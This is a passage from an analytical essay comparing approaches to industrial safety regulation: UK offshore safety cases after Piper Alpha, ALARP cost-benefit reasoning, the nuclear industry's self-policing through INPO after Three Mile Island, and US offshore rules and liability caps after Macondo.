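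Cullen doubted that more visits of the same kind would have been enough, and he questioned whether such inspections could ever test how a company managed safety. The inspectors sampled the state of the platform, but the worst faults lay in how Occidental managed it, such as poor briefings between shifts.

Piper Alpha is therefore weak evidence that a company can obey every rule and still have a disaster. Workers often ignored the written permit procedure, and the platform recorded only 13 evacuation drills in a six-month period when it should have held one every week. A better inspector could have discovered the missed drills and the blocked sprinklers under either kind of law. Cullen's case for changing the law is stronger for dangers that arise when separate parts interact. Separate rules about valves, fire pumps and living quarters might all be sensible, but somebody still has to work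 out what happens when oil from another company's platform burns next to a gas pipeline beneath occupied living quarters, and Occidental was best placed to do that.

Cullen also objected that prescriptive rules discouraged good new ideas and risked putting compliance ahead of wider safety. He endorsed a witness's view that nobody could legislate for safety. The witness headed the British subsidiary of the oil company Conoco and had an obvious interest in lighter rules. But Cullen wanted to keep detailed requirements in some areas and to make companies justify to a regulator what they had previously decided for themselves, so his own proposals did not amount to deregulation.

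### The 106 recommendations

Cullen published his report in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 recommendations. The first was to require the operator of every installation to submit a safety case. Others dealt with drills, escape routes, lifeboats, standby vessels and the permit system. He also wanted to replace most of the detailed regulations with ones that set goals, supported by non-binding guidance on how to meet those goals.

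Cullen favoured the transfer of offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the HSE "on balance", as the better place for a single regulator with a new way of working. The department had a conflict of interest, but Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had found no evidence that it put production before safety.

Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, an installation could not operate unless the HSE had accepted its safety case. Companies had to resubmit each case every three years, and many came to see this as a bureaucratic burden. A 2005 revision replaced the resubmissions with one case for the whole life of an installation, a thorough review every five years, and fresh approval for any major change. The HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that a platform running for 25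 years would make six submissions instead of 16, which leaves the regulator more time for inspections. The 2015 regulations that now govern British offshore oil and gas keep the same system, and operating without an accepted case is still an offence.

### What a safety case contains and how the HSE assesses it

A safety case describes the installation, its equipment, its surroundings and the work people do there. It must then argue that the company's management system is good enough to keep the company within the law, including when contractors do the work, and that the company has proper arrangements for auditing itself. It must also argue that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken measures to control them.

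The HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* sets out the steps of the third argument. For a fire that bursts a gas pipeline, the hazard that destroyed Piper Alpha, the operator must work out what could start the fire, including events on other installations that share a pipeline. It must estimate the risk and list possible further precautions, which here might include fireproofing, a shutdown valve closer to the sea and a better-protected refuge. It must then judge the benefit of each and adopt all that are reasonably practicable. It must also explain how it will keep the precautions working, how people will escape, and how it consulted the workers' safety representatives.

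HSE specialists read the case and raise issues with the company. Under the procedure in the HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2022), a late or inadequate answer can delay the decision. The specialists can find a case deficient on any of four grounds:

- The management system is unlikely to keep the company within the law.
- The audit arrangements are unlikely to work.
- The search for hazards is too poor to support decisions about risk.
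- The company could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

An accepted safety case does not prove that an installation is safe. In the HSE's instructions to inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, "demonstrate" means "show" rather than "prove". The specialists who assess a case rely on information from the company, and acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". An assessor could have accepted a good account of Occidental's permit system without learning that the crew ignored it. The system therefore depends on checks and enforcement after acceptance. Inspectors visit the installation, independent specialists check safety-critical equipment, and the company commits an offence if it does not follow the procedures in its own case.

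### Hopkins's five conditions

Hopkins argues that a safety case system works only if it meets five conditions. When he wrote, he thought the United States met two of them.

The first is a hazard-management framework, a legal requirement to identify major hazards, choose controls and keep those controls working. American refineries had long had to do this, and offshore operators had to after Macondo, under the Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). Hopkins thought the United States was also making progress on workforce involvement, because employers had to consult workers about hazards. In Britain and Australia the law also requires inspectors to consult elected workers' representatives, although unions often complain that this does not happen properly.

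The United States lacked the other three, including the requirement to make a case to the regulator. American operators had to write hazard plans, but no regulator judged them before work began.

Another is a competent and independent regulator. Hopkins's example is a British Air Force Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The Air Force had written and approved the Nimrod's safety case itself, and the case missed the hazards that caused the crash. An official review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". To catch such errors, regulators must be able to argue with a company's engineers as equals, so governments have to pay them far more than they usually pay inspectors. Hopkins doubted that the American offshore regulator intended to do this work, because its director had said in 2012 that it would do very few audits itself.

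The last is the operator's general duty of care to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Hopkins thinks this duty is what lifts a safety case system above "blind compliance". If a reasonable operator would have found and controlled a hazard, a company cannot defend itself by saying that no rule covered it or that it completed a hazard study.

BP's dispute with OSHA after the Texas City explosion shows the difference. In 2009 OSHA proposed further fines of $87 million, partly because existing relief valves at the refinery did not meet an American Petroleum Institute standard. BP replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice", and that OSHA could not call it accepted good practice because valves at most other American refineries did not meet it either. Hopkins argues that under a general duty, the central question would have been whether BP had done everything reasonably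 practicable to reduce the risk.

British experience supports Hopkins's claim that a general duty needs the other conditions. Occidental had been under such a duty offshore since 1977, eleven years before the fire, but it never had to argue its case to a regulator able to challenge it. The 2003 leak on Forties Alpha is harder to explain. BP needed an accepted safety case to run that platform lawfully, yet a gas line corroded until it burst. The law allowed BP to be punished afterwards but had not ensured that it maintained the pipe. Hopkins concedes that safety cases do not yet cover many of the organisational causes of accidents. Major accidents are also so rare that it is hard to tell whether the safety case system reduces them, and critics have questioned its continuing value, for example in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018).

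### How much safety is reasonably practicable?

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" requires a company to weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. The court added, in a passage quoted in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should carry. The ALARP test of gross disproportion comes from this judgment, and HSE guidance counts time and trouble as costs as well as money.

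No court has said exactly where gross disproportion begins, and the HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, so a precaution may cost up to three times what its benefits are worth before they consider the cost grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, they use a factor of 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. The HSE directorate that covered offshore installations adopted similar rules of thumb.

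Suppose a new shutdown valve would protect 100 workers on a platform for 20 years and cut each worker's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 a year. These figures are invented. The valve would avert an expected 100 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.2 deaths.

The HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of one workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. The benefit of the valve is therefore 0.2 × £2,264,000 = £452,800. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company should be ready to spend up to £1,358,400. It would have to fit a valve costing £1 million, although the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the valve cost £5 million, the company could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. The HSE also discounts future safety benefits by about 1.5 per cent a year, which would lower the limit to roughly £1.2 million.

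The calculation depends on a reduction in risk that nobody can observe. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 a year for each of 100 workers is equivalent to preventing one accident that kills all of them every 10,000 years, and no platform has a record long enough to check this. If the company's consultants decided that the valve would prevent such an accident only once in 100,000 years, the limit would fall from about £1.36 million to about £136,000. A company that did not want to buy the valve could therefore dispute the estimated risk reduction.

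The HSE therefore does not let a company rely on this calculation alone, or use it to justify falling below established good practice. It also expects companies to test how much the result changes when the assumptions change. In 2005 it dropped the specific requirement that every safety case include a numerical risk assessment, but it still expects one where circumstances call for it.

Hopkins welcomes this retreat and also objects to the calculation on moral grounds. Economists' estimates of the value of a life rise with a country's wealth. By his rough reckoning, they could make a life in Japan worth more than a hundred times a life in Nigeria. A pipeline company that used these estimates could justify spending far less on safety in Nigeria, which he considers indefensible.

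If ALARP largely means doing what good companies do, the standard depends on what the industry already does, and BP's argument that most refineries had similar relief valves regains some force. British courts have held that following common practice is not always enough, because a safer method may have been reasonably practicable, but an inspector can insist on that method only if they know it exists.

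## The view that an industry should police itself: Three Mile Island and INPO

The practical argument for letting nuclear power companies inspect one another is that the people most likely to know of a safer method mostly work for the companies that run the reactors. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, told the nuclear industry to police itself. Two months later American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* set out to explain why the arrangement had succeeded.

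### How the reactor lost its cooling water

In the reactor that failed, pumps pushed water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid. This water heated a separate loop of water, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser kept the pressure steady. Operators had no gauge for the amount of water around the core, so they judged it from the water level in the pressuriser.

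At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the pumps feeding the separate loop stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but the core went on giving off heat. The pressure rose, and a relief valve above the pressuriser opened to let off steam. It should have closed after about ten seconds, but it stuck open and the reactor's cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

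Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. By then the pressure was falling, and some of the remaining water turned to steam, which pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level there rose while the reactor was emptying. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill up, so they cut the emergency flow to a trickle. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was boiling.

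The main pumps began to shake as steam passed through them, and within two hours the operators had switched them all off. The water level then fell below the top of the core. At 6.22 a.m. somebody closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, but the fuel was already overheating. Inspections years later showed that about half of it had melted.

The containment building held most of the radioactive material. One Commission estimate was 0.7 extra cancer deaths from the release among the two million people living within 50 miles, which means a roughly even chance of no extra deaths. The Commission put the accident's cost at one to two billion dollars.

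### What the Kemeny Commission concluded

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. Other investigators blamed the operators, but the commission examined why trained people had cut the flow. It found that even senior operators did not know the plant well enough to make sense of what was happening, and that the written procedures were confusing enough to support the wrong decision.

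Operators in an earlier, very similar accident had also turned off the emergency cooling, in circumstances that happened to be less dangerous. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor systems, warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. His warning is the best evidence in the Commission's report for making companies share what they learn, because it shows that somebody in the industry already knew how to prevent the accident.

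The Commission also thought that regulators and engineers had spent years studying the wrong accident. They had focused on what they considered the worst possible equipment failure, the sudden break of a huge pipe. Such a break leaves no time for people to act, so designers concentrated on automatic equipment. They assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could survive a small leak. But a small leak develops slowly, and the outcome may depend on whether the operators understand it. Small failures are also much more common. A utility could therefore have met every rule about large breaks even if its operators could not recognise a stuck valve.

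The Kemeny Commission found a similar gap at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). When NRC staff labelled a safety problem "generic", meaning that it affected many plants, a plant could get its licence without solving it. The Kemeny Commission suspected that the label had become a convenient way to postpone difficult decisions.

The Commission made self-policing its first recommendation, but it also wanted strict federal standards, so its recommendations do not support replacing the regulator with an industry group. It studied only one plant, that plant's suppliers and the NRC, and it applied its conclusions to the rest of the industry only to the extent that these were typical.

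### Why one company's accident endangers the others

Rees writes that before the accident, officials described each nuclear utility as an "island unto itself". The accident convinced utility executives that they depended on one another. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives in a speech, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted from Rees's book in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services and Nuclear Power Industries*).

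The argument is that people frightened by an accident at one reactor come to fear all reactors. Governments can make electricity in other ways, so they can close the other plants or refuse to license new ones. A careful company can therefore lose its investment because of a careless one, however much it spends on its own plant. This gives it a financial reason to find out how other companies run their reactors and to press the bad ones to improve.

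The economists Taylor and Wolak think banks lack this incentive. Governments regard finance as essential and will not close the whole sector over one bank's recklessness. Nuclear utilities also had less to gain from taking risks, because government agencies regulated their revenues.

Events partly support Rees's argument. Several European countries decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan, although their own reactors had not failed. American utilities ordered hardly any reactors for decades after Three Mile Island, but they had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, so the accident was only one of the causes.

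Rees called the result "communitarian regulation". In his account, utilities follow INPO's standards partly because their peers expect it, and a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves partly replaces the penalties used elsewhere. His argument has two weak points. An accident at one company would hurt the others, but so would bad publicity, so the companies have a common reason to hide problems as well as to fix them. And a common interest in safety does not by itself give anyone power over a company that ignores it.

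### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and its *Lessons Learned* describes how INPO worked in about 2010. There were then 104 American reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, and INPO inspected each site every two years. In 1991 the average interval between inspections was shorter, about 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

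An inspection team in 2010 had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent, then two weeks on site, where they watched people at work and tested the operators in a control-room simulator. They took another week or two to write the report and review it with INPO's president. The borrowed inspectors took home what they had learned about other plants.

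INPO had about 400 employees in 2010, including some 60 on loan, and a budget of $99 million. Utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire inspectors able to argue with a plant's engineers as equals. Hopkins thought governments seldom pay enough to do this. The disadvantage is that the inspected companies pay the inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can therefore be impartial, and has criticized some inspections as not rigorous enough.

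INPO does not want plants to work by ticking boxes, so its inspectors compare a plant with broad objectives rather than a checklist. These objectives go beyond the legal minimum and leave the utility to choose the means. In December 1985, for instance, inspectors judged Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant against the objective that managers should monitor and improve the plant's activities. They found that managers spent too little time watching and coaching their staff, and recommended that they do more. An inspector enforcing detailed rules might have found nothing to cite. But an objective this broad leaves much to the inspectors' judgement, and a defensive manager can dispute such a finding more easily than a missed test or a broken valve.

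Each site receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In about 2010 roughly 40 per cent of sites had a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO showed a site's detailed results only to the utility's chief executive and site managers, but once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At the dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

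INPO has since added continuous monitoring between inspections. An INPO executive vice president said in an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), that every station now reports the same data and that INPO sorts the stations into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70 per cent were in the category needing the least attention. INPO's own staff had fallen to 300, with about 60 more people on loan.

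### Training and insurance

Operator training, which had failed badly at Three Mile Island, is the only part of INPO's work with a direct place in federal regulation. Utilities must have their training programmes accredited and, as of 2026, renew the accreditation every six years. A board of 16 to 24 people from the industry, universities and other fields, including some whom the NRC nominates, makes the decisions. Five members sit on each case, three of whom must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks the process every year but does not accredit the programmes itself.

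Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to listen to INPO. Most utilities insure their plants against damage and lost power with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company the industry owns jointly. In 2010 the insurer's staff could visit INPO at least once a year to see the plants' grades, though they could not take copies, and the insurer charged lower premiums for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had an equally strict system of oversight, which no utility had tried to do.

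### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant shows how far INPO could push a utility unwilling to listen. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the case in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of the company's board. The letter is public because the utility's president, John Austin (1988), later forwarded it to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found the plant's performance declining. They told the company's top two executives that supervisors were unwilling to correct poor work, and that plant managers expected head office to overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again because he thought the company's response was defensive. In June 1986 the NRC made a similar criticism, describing a compliance culture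 in which managers showed "a focus on compliance concerns" and did not acknowledge or correct the root causes of problems.

In October 1986 INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put one on each shift to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, and when that achieved nothing they went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes the shutdown to inattentive control-room operators and the failure of plant and corporate managers to identify and correct the problem.

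The company's own interviews described worse conduct than it had reported to INPO. Witnesses alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that another time only one person was there while the reactors were running. Operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands. The company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews, and agreed only when Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts.

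Philadelphia Electric's executives argued that Peach Bottom was an exception, because their other nuclear plant, Limerick, was doing well. Pate thought Limerick was the exception, because it was new and he had found that utilities gave new plants their best people. When INPO's inspectors reported more problems in October 1987, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised the company.

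Pate advised the board that moving the same managers into new positions would not change the company's culture. He noted that the operators had lost their jobs while nobody at head office had been held accountable. He also objected to the growing number of outside monitors and committees in the recovery plan because he thought they weakened the responsibility of ordinary managers. This is a reasonable worry, but outside monitors from General Electric had exposed the sleeping operators.

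Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA, 2019). Several other top executives lost their jobs. In August the NRC fined the company and its co-owners $1.25 million, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported was the largest fine in the agency's history.

Pate's letter supports a more modest view of INPO's influence at Peach Bottom than the one taken by the National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill. The Commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, and treated the case as the one that established INPO's "clout". INPO had correctly identified the management problems more than two years before the shutdown, but it had no power to close the plant, which ran for almost 15 months after receiving the lowest grade. Pate himself attributed the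 shutdown to the reports of operators sleeping. The insurer had been entitled to copies of INPO's reports on Peach Bottom since November 1984, but that had not been enough to get the problems fixed either. INPO's criticism became much harder to ignore once the reactors were shut down and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them.

### INPO and the regulator

INPO depends on the NRC's legal powers, and the NRC benefits from INPO's expertise. In 2010 the two met formally four times a year, and INPO notified the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. GAO found in 1991 that the NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's reports there, check that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety problem, and leave the reports at the plant. The inspectors could not base regulatory action on the reports.

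GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it did find that in 1982 the NRC had cut back its special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar work. A larger shift may be happening now. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also defended plans to reduce the NRC's inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO membership is voluntary, and several start-ups that want to build reactors are hesitating to join. If the NRC withdraws because INPO is effective, it also weakens the threat that made Philadelphia Electric listen to INPO.

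### What secrecy protects and what it hides

INPO's inspectors need plant workers to admit mistakes and criticise their managers. Workers may be more willing to do this if the inspectors' report will not reach a newspaper, a court or an official who can fine their employer. When INPO circulates a lesson from one plant to the others, it removes the plant's name.

Critical Mass, a project of the consumer group Public Citizen, sued the NRC for reports that INPO had given it about events at nuclear plants. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the federal district court in Washington wrote that the NRC and INPO both considered confidentiality indispensable to the reports' quality. INPO said it would stop sharing the reports voluntarily if they became public, and would fight any attempt to make it share them. The appeals court ruled for the NRC in August 1992. According to the Environmental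 Law Reporter's summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally release.

The people who gave evidence about candour worked for INPO and the NRC, and both organizations had an interest in the answer. Their argument is still plausible, because fear of punishment had kept some workers at BP's Texas City refinery from reporting incidents. But INPO could publish a plant's grade and still protect the workers who speak to its inspectors. While the grades are secret, people who live near a reactor cannot find out whether the industry considers it one of the best or worst.

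INPO's secrecy also reduced what the NRC told the public. When the NRC learns of a fault that may affect several plants, it can send utilities a public information notice. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which NRC staff had decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved relief valves with wrong settings at three plants. The public lost only a limited amount of information, because the NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year and utilities' own reports of such events were public. Even so, GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

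Public Citizen later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It accused the NRC of failing to address problems that INPO had raised in all eight areas it examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. We should expect some difference, because INPO asks for more than the law does. But without seeing INPO's reports, nobody outside the industry and the NRC can tell whether the NRC overlooked a danger or declined to enforce a standard that the law didn't require.

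The Peach Bottom case suggests that secrecy can also protect bad managers. Philadelphia Electric's executives withstood three years of confidential criticism from INPO, but the company's president resigned five days after the letter got outside the company. The board had had the letter for nearly three weeks by then, so the timing does not show whether he resigned because of the board or the publicity.

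## The view that binding rules and penalties come first

Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom for more than two years, and its top executives left only after the NRC had shut the plant. People who distrust both company culture and peer inspection would expect this, because they think companies cut risk when the rules are specific, the inspectors are independent and failure is expensive.

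### Why goals and good intentions may not be enough

The argument starts with production pressure. A drilling company pays for every day of delay, but a manager may never see a blowout in a whole career. *Lessons Learned*, part of the National Commission's report on Macondo, found that officials made a series of decisions that saved BP, Halliburton and Transocean time and money without fully appreciating the risks. In a booklet quoted by Weaver (2014) in *Offshore Safety in the Wake of the Macondo Disaster*, Norway's offshore regulator compares its job to Sisyphus repeatedly pushing a stone uphill, because companies' attention drifts from safety to dollars when all is going well. On this view, binding rules help because a required test stays required even when it is inconvenient.

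Goal-setting law favours the company, which knows its own plant much better than an inspector does. One estimate that nobody can check may decide whether a new shutdown valve counts as reasonable. An inspector needs expertise and data to dispute such an estimate, but needs much less to see that a required valve is missing. Hopkins proposes paying regulators enough to argue with a company's engineers. The American record gives little reason to expect that this will happen. Weaver reports that the budget of the Minerals Management Service, the old offshore regulator, fell steeply in the 1990s just as deepwater drilling began to grow rapidly, and that in 2010 its inspectors still had no formal training programme or exam.

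Culture is even harder to enforce, because a court needs proof that somebody broke a specific requirement. In August 2009, a well off Australia blew out after its cement seal failed. Halliburton had done the cementing, but *Lessons Learned* notes that the government inquiry thought it inappropriate to criticise the company. The operator controlled the work, and Halliburton "was not required or expected to 'value add'" by doing more than follow instructions.

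The argument is weakest against goal-based regulation, because British courts do punish companies that fail in a general duty, as they punished BP after Grangemouth and Forties Alpha. But it is easier to show that a company should have maintained a pipe once the pipe has burst. An inspector who wants to stop a job before an accident has a stronger case if the company has clearly failed to meet a specific requirement.

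### Inspectors who do not answer for the schedule

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to non-combat causes. In 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing 129 people, after a defective pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Within 54 days the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies each submarine's watertight hull and the systems its crew would need to recover from flooding.

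SUBSAFE separates safety decisions from the schedule. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and delivery date may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another office enforces compliance. The Navy had not lost a certified submarine by the time the National Commission reported in 2011. The Commission calls SUBSAFE self-policing because the Navy inspects itself. The program also supports the case for binding rules, because managers cannot relax the requirements to save time. But oil companies, unlike the Navy, have shareholders and competitors, so a government regulator would have to provide the independent check.

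The Minerals Management Service enforced its rules badly. Weaver summarises a 2010 report by the Interior Department's inspector general, which found that some operators "shopped around" for an engineer who would approve a request. Others waited for the inspector to leave before doing anything that might bring a violation notice. The agency issued 2,298 such notices in 2009 and had records of follow-up inspections for only 50 of them, about 2 per cent. Operators certified their own corrections on a form that did not put them under oath. Supporters of strict rules can therefore say that the United States had never properly tried them offshore. Opponents can answer that regulators are often as short of money and staff as the agency was.

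The Interior Department reopened the argument over independence in 2026, when it recombined its offshore leasing and safety bureaus. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from the office of the Democratic congressman Jared Huffman, reports that the administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 per cent. The department counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, and it has ordered the new agency's director to expand the inspection programme.

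### Two voluntary programmes that failed

*Lessons Learned* praises INPO but insists that self-policing can only supplement government oversight. It gives two warnings from other industries.

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, set up a programme to supervise the largest investment banks. The SEC was trying to fill a gap that Congress had left in the law as finance became more global, and to do so without new legislation. Banks joined voluntarily, and the SEC left them to assess their own risks. Bear Stearns and others had borrowed heavily to invest in securities backed by home loans, and they did not allow for a sharp fall in house prices. In 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

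The other warning concerns coal ash, the toxic residue left when power stations burn coal. Political opposition had blocked federal and state rules on storing it. The electric utilities that had opposed the rules relied instead on a voluntary "Action Plan" written by an industry group, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash across a large part of Roane County and into its rivers.

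Neither case shows that binding rules would have worked. The SEC's own staff might have misjudged house prices too, and a rule on ash might not have covered the fault in that dam. Neither programme resembled INPO, which has outside inspectors. The cases are better evidence that a voluntary scheme can take the place of regulation. The utilities' plan gave the government a reason not to regulate coal ash, much as INPO's work gave the NRC a reason to cut its inspections of plant management in 1982.

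### Liability and the offshore cap

A company that must pay for all the damage it causes has a reason to look for hazards that no inspector knows about. American law weakened that reason offshore. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. When the Macondo well blew out, the Act capped liability for damages from an offshore spill at $75 million. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the cap did not apply if the company

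- was guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct,
- had violated a federal safety regulation, or
- failed to report the spill or cooperate in removing the oil.

A fund financed by a tax of 8 cents a barrel could pay up to $1 billion more for certain damages, but that money came from the whole industry.

Some invented figures show how a cap on liability affects safety spending. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a blowout on one well from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a blowout would do $10 billion of damage to other people. A company liable for all of the damage saves an expected 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million, so the precaution is worth buying. With liability capped at $75 million, the expected saving is only 1/1,000 × $75 million = $75,000, far less than the precaution costs. Removing the cap does not fully solve the problem for small companies. A company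 worth $500 million would go bankrupt before paying more than that, so its expected saving is at most $500,000, which is still less than the cost.

In a blowout the company also loses its well, its oil and its reputation. If those losses exceeded about $1.9 billion in this example, the precaution would pay for itself even with the cap. People therefore disagree about how much the cap mattered at Macondo. Jones (2010), in *Drill Baby . . . Spill Baby*, argues that it contributed to the disaster. *The Macondo Anniversary and Liability Caps*, an article from the economics research institute Resources for the Future, accepts that caps raise risk but calls the incentive argument "overblown". Its author thinks that reputational damage is already a massive incentive, and that incentives do not help a company that has poor information or misreads it. The way BP's executives misread the warnings before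 Texas City fits this explanation.

Under the exception for broken safety regulations, a company that breaks a specific rule is exposed to unlimited damages. If no rule applies, as with several critical steps at Macondo, the victims may have to prove gross negligence instead, which is harder.

BP waived the cap and put $20 billion into an account to compensate people and businesses. It had paid $71 million in fines over Texas City, less than 1 per cent of that amount. By 11 December 2010 the fund's administrators had paid more than $2.4 billion to over 164,000 claimants. The National Commission expected the damages to reach tens of billions of dollars, and the courts had not yet settled what BP owed in fines. But the next company to cause a spill might not waive the cap, or might not have $20 billion.

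The Commission urged Congress to raise the liability cap significantly and to make companies prove they could pay. At the time, companies had to show they could cover between $35 million and $150 million. Opponents said that insurers would stop covering offshore drilling and that smaller companies would have to leave. The Commission thought this concern was fair but did not accept that companies unable to pay for their accidents should be allowed to pass on the cost. It suggested, among other options, a shared insurance pool with higher premiums for riskier companies, similar to the nuclear utilities' insurer. Nuclear operators also have a liability limit, under the Price-Anderson Act.

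### The well-control rule, 2016 to 2026

The main prescriptive response to Macondo came six years later, in April 2016, when the new safety bureau, BSEE, issued *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), usually called the well-control rule. It made all or part of several industry standards legally binding, including a 2012 standard on blowout preventers. It also set requirements for well design, casing, cementing, real-time monitoring of wells, and equipment to contain a leak at the seabed.

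Presidents have ordered three reviews of the rule since then. The Trump administration began the first in 2017 and published a looser version in May 2019. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* notes that this followed reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from the original rule. Environmental groups sued, alleging that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the original. The Biden administration tightened the rule in August 2023, when the Interior Department (2023) said that the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions". In February 2026, under the second Trump administration, BSEE proposed reversing part of the 2023 version.

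| Requirement | 2023 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start investigating a failed blowout preventer | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
| Report data on the failure | To BSEE and its chosen outside body | Only to the outside body, if BSEE has chosen one |
| Qualifications of independent equipment checkers | Send to BSEE with the permit application | Keep on file and supply on request |

These changes are small. BSEE estimates that they would save the affected companies $434,412 over ten years and expects no harm to safety (Federal Register, 2026). It also says that the 2019 version left most of the 2016 rule unchanged. The 2026 proposal would keep the 2023 requirement that a blowout preventer be able to seal the well against the highest pressure expected at the surface, with some exceptions.

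The waivers may matter more than the revisions. A waiver exempts a company from a requirement, and the total does not separate sensible exceptions for unusual wells from favours. The Interior Department has also proposed changes to the live monitoring of blowout preventers on Arctic wells, which have their own 2016 rule.

### Rules that lag and fines that come late

Detailed rules can be out of date for years. American offshore law often adopts a particular edition of an industry standard, and a newer edition has no legal force until the government issues another rule. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated 40 such standards. For tension-leg platforms, which float but are tied to the seabed, it replaced the 1997 edition of the standard with the 2010 edition.

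BSEE expected the new rule to add no cost, because companies had already moved from the 1997 methods to the newer standards while the old rule was still in force. The new rule therefore did not cause the improvement. It mainly lets inspectors hold a careless company to what others already do. Slow rulemaking is more serious when the technology is new. Weaver reports that the Minerals Management Service spent nine years on a draft rule for backup controls on deepwater blowout preventers and never finished it.

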